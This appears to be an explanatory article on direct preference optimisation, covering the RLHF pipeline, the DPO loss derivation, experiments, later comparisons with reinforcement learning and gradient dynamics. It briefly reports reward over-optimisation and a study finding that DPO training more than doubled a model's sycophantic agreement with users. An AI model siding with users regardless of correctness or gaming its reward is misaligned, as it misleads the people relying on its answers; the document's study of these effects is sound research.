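# Direct preference optimisation: the objective, its temperature, and the choice of rejected responses

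## Preference pairs, likelihoods and reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO optimises the same objective with a single loss function (a function whose value training lowers) and no separate scoring model.

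DPO took some months to catch on. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no clearly influential model used it until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed a surprisingly low learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters). Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 were the first such models, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct later used DPO or a close variant. Reinforcement learning has since produced slightly better results in several comparisons, but Lambert reports that DPO is still widely used because it is much simpler to run.

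### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

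P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, any training step that lowers one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

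The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The literature borrows the word "policy" from reinforcement learning for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and writes π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. If y consists of the tokens t_1 to t_T, then

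π(y | x) = π(t_1 | x) × π(t_2 | x, t_1) × … × π(t_T | x, t_1, …, t_{T−1})

Such products quickly become tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Software therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and the same response has a log-probability of about −44.6. (All logarithms here are natural.) Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities because their sums have more negative terms.

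The last token of a complete response is a special end-of-response token. A chat model generates tokens until it produces this one or reaches its length limit. The end-of-response token has a logit and a probability like any other, and its probability is included in the product. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response has three tokens: "Canberra", a full stop and the end-of-response token, with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The response has probability 0.513 and log-probability −0.667. Without the final factor, the product would give the combined probability of all responses that begin with "Canberra.", including longer ones. An empty response also has a well-defined probability, since it consists of the end-of-response token alone.

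Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use these quantities in training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to lower the negative log-probability of each response. In the example above, the loss is 0.667, and raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers it to 0.380. Pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of training on general text, uses the same loss, but in SFT developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. SFT has no rejected responses, and responses other than the targets lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to 1.

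### Measuring how far a model has moved

Both RLHF and DPO compare the policy with a reference model, written π_ref. This is a frozen copy of the model from which training started, usually the model that SFT produced. For a single response, the natural comparison is the log-ratio, log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is positive if the policy now gives the response more probability than the reference model does. Averaging the log-ratio over all possible responses, with the policy's own probabilities as weights, gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

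D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping the two models gives 0.511, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one.

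The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the policy first, as here, it grows large when the policy puts probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.50 under the reference model to 0.99 under the policy, the divergence is 0.64. A rise from 0.01 to 0.50 is also 49 percentage points, but gives a divergence of 1.61.

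The sum over every possible response to a real prompt has too many terms to compute. Lambert explains that, in practice, software estimates it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log-ratios.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The labels are relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct and may only be clearer or less wrong than the alternative, so both responses in a pair may be right or both wrong. In mathematics and similar fields, developers can build pairs automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. The format also discards the strength of a preference. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic asked labellers to place each comparison on an eight-point scale, then reduced the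 answer to a binary label for training.

To learn from such labels, a training method needs some account of how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden strength and sets the probability that one beats another at its share of their combined strength. If the strengths are exponentials of unbounded scores, called rewards and written r(x, y), this becomes

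P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). It squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12. The middle expression is the softmax again, with two rewards in place of the logits, and here too only the difference counts.

Suppose one response has a reward of 1.5 and another a reward of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first response about 77% of the time. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same prediction, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change their differences. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

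The Bradley-Terry model is a fairly strong assumption about judges. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C about 84% of the time. Real judges may not be this consistent, especially if they disagree with each other about what makes a response good. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair. Developers rely on it because it is simple and the results are acceptable.

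### The older procedure in three stages

The standard RLHF recipe took its familiar form with InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, largely written by people. Lambert puts the number of examples at roughly 10,000. Most of the effort at this stage goes into writing a good response to every prompt. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, and this is one reason to move on to preferences.

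In the second stage, developers sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. The reward model is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single score in place of the logits. Its loss for each pair comes straight from the Bradley-Terry formula:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

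For the two responses above, with rewards of 1.5 and 0.3, the loss is 0.26 if the judge chose the first and 1.46 if the judge chose the second. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, usually in a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this stage.

Most of the expense is in the labels. Lambert outlines a contract of about $500,000, fairly small for the industry, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches of comparisons for six weeks and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. DPO does not remove this cost, since it trains on the same kind of pairs. Using strong language models as judges instead of people has reduced it, and most popular preference datasets now rely on such judgements.

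The third stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It generates a response to each prompt (InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here), the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

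with the average taken over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty. For a single response, this means subtracting β times its log-ratio from its score. If the reward model gives 1.5, the log-ratio is 3 and β is 0.1, the response earns 1.2.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a trainer cannot differentiate this objective through the sampling step and has to estimate the gradient from samples, which makes the third stage the most awkward of the three. Rafailov and colleagues describe the whole procedure as complex and often unstable, and attribute much of its computation to training several language models and generating text from the policy throughout training.

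Developers may let reinforcement learning run much longer than supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Lambert reproduces the training times and processor counts for Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. Supervised fine-tuning took 36 hours on four sets of 256 processors, one set for each candidate learning rate, or about 37,000 processor-hours. A full sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run. The first reinforcement learning runs lasted about five days, including at least one lost to instability, and a later extension ran for another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. These figures are only a loose guide to how DPO compares with classic RLHF, because the extension rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas classic RLHF would use a reward model of human preferences.

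### Why the penalty is there

Without the KL term, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1.5 and 1.4, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Keeping that even split gives an average reward of 1.45 with no penalty. Always giving the first response raises the reward to 1.5, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.693, and the penalty is β times that divergence. The even split is therefore better when β is 1, at 1.45 against 0.81, but always giving the first response is slightly better when β is 0.05, at 1.465 against 1.45.

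The main reason for caution is that a gap of 0.1 between two scores may just be error in the reward model. The reward model was trained on the fine-tuned model's responses, so Rafailov and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the policy where the scores are accurate. They add that it keeps responses varied and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Lambert describes direct evidence for the first concern, a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only as a check. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Practitioners call this over-optimisation. In bad cases, the policy repeats text, switches language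 or fills its answers with stray characters. A stronger penalty reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the score is still an imperfect measure of what people want.

### What is left for a DPO user to choose

DPO keeps the supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs, but replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with one loss on the pairs. The user still has to choose the reference model, the value of β and the rejected responses.

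Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the fine-tuned model that generated the pairs as the reference model. If that model is not available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that instead. They leave the choice of β to the user, and Lambert notes that the best value depends on the model and the data.

In the original outline of direct preference optimisation, both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference model, and people decide which one is rejected. Later, the developers of Olmo 3 and of SmolLM 3, a small open model, independently took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is from the same family and has roughly a fiftieth of the parameters. No judge had to compare the responses, because the larger model's response was always the chosen one. The loss requires only that the policy and the reference model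 can each assign the rejected text a probability, which they can do for any string of tokens, including a randomly picked wrong label or an empty answer.

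## How the loss removes the separate reward model

DPO begins with the objective that reinforcement learning maximises in the third stage of RLHF. This objective has an exact solution, which gives the best policy for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. This turned the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy directly.

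### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two sums then combine into one:

Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to 1 over all responses. In general they do not, so the next step is to divide them by their total, the partition function:

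Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The result is a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now D_KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the products to sum to 1.

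The two responses from the previous section have rewards of 1.5 and 1.4 and reference probabilities of 0.5 each. When β is 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, and the objective is 1.451, barely above the 1.450 of an even split. When β is 0.05, the optimal probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and the objective is 1.472. Always giving the first response would score 1.465 at this β.

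Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ responses of 200 tokens.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is still too expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the subtraction removes Z(x):

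r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The final step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training and put the result into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here a response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio, and the margin is the expression inside σ. Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each response. The policy does not need to generate text.

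Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, and that partway through training the policy gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The log-ratios are ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln 0.5 = −0.693. The gap between them is ln 3, or 1.099, because the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have tripled from 1:2 to 3:2. The margin is β times this gap. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.110, σ of the margin is 0.527 and the loss is 0.64. At β = 1 the margin is 1.099, σ of the margin is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model agree, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the value of β.

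### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, like the two pairs of rewards in the previous section that differed by 100. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so their ratio does not change. For example, scoring every answer to one question ten points too high does not change the optimal policy.

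Theorem 1 of the paper shows that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log (π/π_ref), for some policy π. This is the member of the class for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example with rewards of 1.5 and 1.4 and β = 1, subtracting log Z(x), or 1.451, leaves 0.049 and −0.051, which are the log-ratios of the optimal policy, log (0.525/0.5) and log (0.475/0.5). DPO can therefore use only rewards of this form and still represent any pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences.

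The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists among all possible distributions over responses. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise states that the formula for π* holds for optimisation over the whole space of policies. A network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent that policy, and training may not find it even if it can.

The pairs in a dataset may also be too few to identify the right policy. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat the loss as that of a two-class classifier (chosen and rejected) and note that it places only one condition on two probabilities. In the pair above, probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 have the same ratio as 0.3 and 0.2, so they give the same loss, although the policy would then rarely produce either response. Only comparisons with other responses could show how the remaining 95% of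 the probability should be distributed.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, the model had to write positive continuations of film review openings. The researchers used an existing sentiment classifier to choose the preferred continuation in each pair. Because the preferences came from this classifier, they could measure each policy's true reward and plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model, a fine-tuned GPT-2-large.

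The baselines included supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without a reference model. Two other baselines used PPO, one with a learned reward model and one with the true reward, taken directly from the classifier. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even PPO with the true reward.

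The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preferences from an earlier project. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens and is unrelated to β. PPO got much worse at higher sampling temperatures, while DPO was more stable. On news articles, which neither had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

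People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 favoured a different method depending on its prompt. It preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked which summary was more concise as well as better, but 47% of the time with a simpler prompt.

The third task was single-turn dialogue, using Pythia-2.8B and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses. It roughly matched "best of 128", which samples 128 responses and keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model. A publicly available PPO model never did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B, so best of 128 served as a rough stand-in for PPO.

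"Direct Preference Optimization" reports experiments with little tuning of β, so the results may understate how well DPO can perform. PPO is harder to run well, though, and the study included only a few implementations of it. The experiments are good evidence that DPO works with much less computation, but weaker evidence that it beats well-run reinforcement learning.

### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

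Most later comparisons favour methods that generate new responses during training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) list academic, industrial and open-source examples in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They find this puzzling because they prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. Passing preferences through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy cannot add new human judgements.

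One experiment isolated the difference between offline and online training by using the DPO loss for both. It trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same starting model and hyperparameters for each version. The offline version learned from the original preference pairs. The online version used a reward model fitted to those pairs to score 25 responses sampled from the policy for each prompt, then learned from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy that had finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

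This experiment suggests that the origin of the pairs matters more than the choice between DPO and a reinforcement learning algorithm. The two can also be very close. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that online DPO is equivalent to a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with two responses per prompt. GRPO is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

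Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. If it arose only because extra samples made optimisation easier, more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set hardly improved the results. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from the pairs, and the second stage then has to search only the policies that are best under simple rules, whereas DPO searches all policies. This explanation is supported by their finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size as the policy. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

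### Three assumptions behind the derivation

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Swamy and colleagues note that this is not reasonable for labels pooled from many raters. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants of DPO for mixed populations, including one that minimises the largest regret of any group. The objection applies equally to RLHF, because its reward model normally uses the same formula.

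Pairs that developers construct by rule depart from the preference model in another way. If the chosen response always comes from the larger of two language models, that response wins with probability 1, which would require an infinite difference in reward. Training on such pairs can still work, but the derivation no longer explains why.

DPO also assumes that the dataset covers the responses that matter. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to responses that the policy generates. DPO has no separate penalty, and Liu and colleagues describe the constraint as only implicit in its use of the reference model. In the worked pair, the combined probability of the two responses fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The loss would be the same whether that 0.1 went to an excellent response or to gibberish. Swamy and colleagues credit Song and colleagues (2024) with proving that, for this reason, offline methods need better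 coverage than online ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that DPO depends on the quality and coverage of its data.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close it, and SimPO, which has no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. In their own experiment, the online and offline versions used the same form of regularisation.

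The third assumption is that the policy can express the optimum. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when it cannot, DPO fits the closest reward that the policy can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each has a probability of one third. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first has a reward higher by 1, so DPO raises θ until the margin between them, which is βθ, equals 1. At β = 1 the probabilities become 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The second response, which is the best, loses most of its probability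 because the policy cannot raise the first without lowering the second. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards would lower θ and increase the average. DPO would do the same if most comparisons were between the first response and the second. This example already has perfect coverage and unlimited labels, so more data in the same proportions would not help.

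A policy with one parameter for three responses is far more constrained than a language model with billions, so the example proves that the failure can happen but gives little indication of how often it does. Gopalan and colleagues offer some evidence from real models. Their variant, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when they trained on pairs from MMLU-Pro itself, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. IPO and DPOP, two older variants with other aims, reached about 32% and 33% after training on UltraFeedback, so DPO's poor result there probably has more than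 one cause.

RLHF has a corresponding weakness, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| What the models can express | Result according to Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | The two methods are equal |
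| The true reward, but not the optimal policy | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| The optimal policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither | Either can win; they are equal if both models can express the same rewards |

Shi and colleagues tested the middle two cases with GPT-2-large and an online version of DPO. RLHF performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, while DPO performed better when they let the whole policy train and restricted the reward model. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, so a weak reward model is a realistic possibility.

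They also explain why DPO may need more data. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token according to the value of everything that could follow it, which is a more complicated function even when the reward is simple. If only k of d features affect the reward, they show that a suitable reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of pairs, while DPO's error shrinks only as d/n. With 4,096 features, of which 5% matter, k log d is about 1,700, so the reward model's advantage is moderate, ignoring the constants in both formulas. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

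Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's 2023 win over PPO to PPO's weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward in the sentiment task, so PPO must have fallen short in the optimisation itself.

### How well the implicit reward generalises

After DPO, anyone with the policy and the reference model can calculate an implicit reward for a new response and use it to rank answers. The ranking is often worse than that of a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that the implicit reward did consistently worse across several datasets, for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues found the same on new pairs from the training distribution, and including the reference model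 made the implicit reward even less accurate.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models. The explicit models were usually more accurate on held-out responses and on reworded or translated responses. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

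They trace the difference to how each model computes its reward. An explicit reward model applies one extra layer to the network's hidden representation of the whole text, which can be similar for two paraphrases. An implicit reward is a sum over the particular tokens in a response, so training can raise the reward for one response while leaving a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lowering it.

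Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards are less accurate because the policy has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it generated no correct cycles.

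This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to rank responses without learning to produce them. It is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' explanation of the gap in generation quality. In this experiment, the policy fitted the training pairs perfectly without learning to write good responses, which is what a DPO user normally wants.

### DPO in current training recipes

In the open recipes of 2025 and 2026, DPO is often a middle stage. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The last stage is now often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all put DPO between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. DPO learning rates remain low. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*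 (2025) reports that 2 × 10⁻⁶ was the best of five values tried between 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The purpose of the DPO stage has also shifted. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents it as a way to keep improving a model's abilities when further fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses no longer helps. Pairing those responses with much worse ones still provided a useful signal. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the dataset had 125,000 of these rule-based pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users regardless of whether they are right, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on the rule-based pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on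 the GPT-judged pairs alone.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO on a related set of Olmo 3 pairs after supervised fine-tuning. The first run converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks, which had not happened to a standard model trained with the same recipe. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and its developers suspected that the mechanisms for spreading tokens evenly among these sub-networks caused the problem. After they switched the mechanisms off for the DPO stage, DPO improved the quality of responses and preserved the model's reasoning.

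Cost is still a reason to choose DPO over reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks, where repeated online interaction would be expensive. Its developers had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts with a stronger language model, and paired each of the best two with each of the worst two, producing about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check, so its developers did not need to train a reward model.

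## What one training step does to the two responses

A training step changes each of the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss. Differentiating the DPO loss shows what that direction is and how large the step will be. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient for one pair as

∇loss = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. The bracket sets the direction. Since training moves against the gradient, a step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The two factors in front set the size of the step. β multiplies it directly, and also affects the margin.

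The weight σ(−margin) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the wrong preference, given the policy's implicit rewards. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and so a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly.

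Without this weight, each step would raise the log-probability gap as much as possible, however large the gap already was. Rafailov and colleagues tried this and found that it can make the language model degenerate.

The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which response the policy now prefers. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5, and training changes these to 0.1 and 0.4. The odds have improved from 1:50 to 1:4, so the margin at β = 1 is ln 12.5, or 2.53, and the weight is only 0.07, even though the policy is still four times as likely to give the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction". The problem is much milder when β is small. At β = 0.1, the same pair has a weight of 0.44.

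### A response of one token

The effect of a step is easiest to calculate when each response is a single token and each logit is a separate parameter. The log-probability of token i is then z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The second term is the same for both responses and cancels in the bracket, which leaves

log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) = z_w − z_l

The derivative of this difference is 1 for the chosen logit, −1 for the rejected logit and 0 for the others. With a learning rate of η, one step adds s = η × β × σ(−margin) to the chosen logit, subtracts s from the rejected logit and does not change the others. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, lowers every logit except the target's, each in proportion to its token's probability.

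The chosen token must gain probability. After the step, its probability is

exp(z_w + s) / [exp(z_w + s) + exp(z_l − s) + rest]

where "rest" is the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s) gives

exp(z_w) / [exp(z_w) + exp(z_l − 2s) + rest × exp(−s)]

The step leaves the numerator unchanged and makes the denominator smaller, so the probability rises. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the rejected token's probability must fall.

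In the vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the second token is the chosen response, the first is the rejected one, and β and the learning rate are both 1 (far higher than any real learning rate). The first step has a weight of 0.5, so the logits become 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.450, 0.450 and 0.100. The margin is now 1 and the weight 0.27. The second step moves the first two logits by 0.27 each, and the probabilities become 0.333, 0.570 and 0.097. The third token's logit stays at 0, but its probability rises and then falls because the sum of the exponentiated logits falls and then rises.

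### What shared parameters change

A real model computes its logits instead of storing them as separate parameters. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, h. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its unembedding, W_i. The token's logit is the inner product of h and W_i, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

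*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves, for one prompt and single-token responses, that the chosen token still cannot lose probability if h is fixed and training changes only the unembeddings. Each step then adds a multiple of h to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's, so the two logits move by equal and opposite amounts, as in the calculation above.

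The guarantee fails once training can change h. The gradient step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, which shifts the logit of every token whose unembedding has a component in that direction. A small example shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose the embeddings have only two entries, the chosen token is "No" with unembedding (1, 0), the rejected token is "Never" with (1, −1), and the only other token is "Yes" with (−1, 2). Then W_w − W_l is (0, 1), so if training changes only h, it increases the second entry of h.

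| Hidden embedding h | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), before training | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| (2, 2) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| (2, 3) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The logit of "No" stays at 2 while the logit of "Never" falls from 1 to −1, so the margin grows and the loss falls. But the logit of "Yes" rises from 0 to 4, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" has made "Yes" its most likely answer.

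Razin and colleagues derive the general conditions by treating the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings as free parameters. The chosen token's probability is more likely to fall if its unembedding is similar to the rejected token's, and if other tokens, especially high-probability ones, have unembeddings that point in the direction W_w − W_l. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, most of what they share cancels in this difference, and what remains may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

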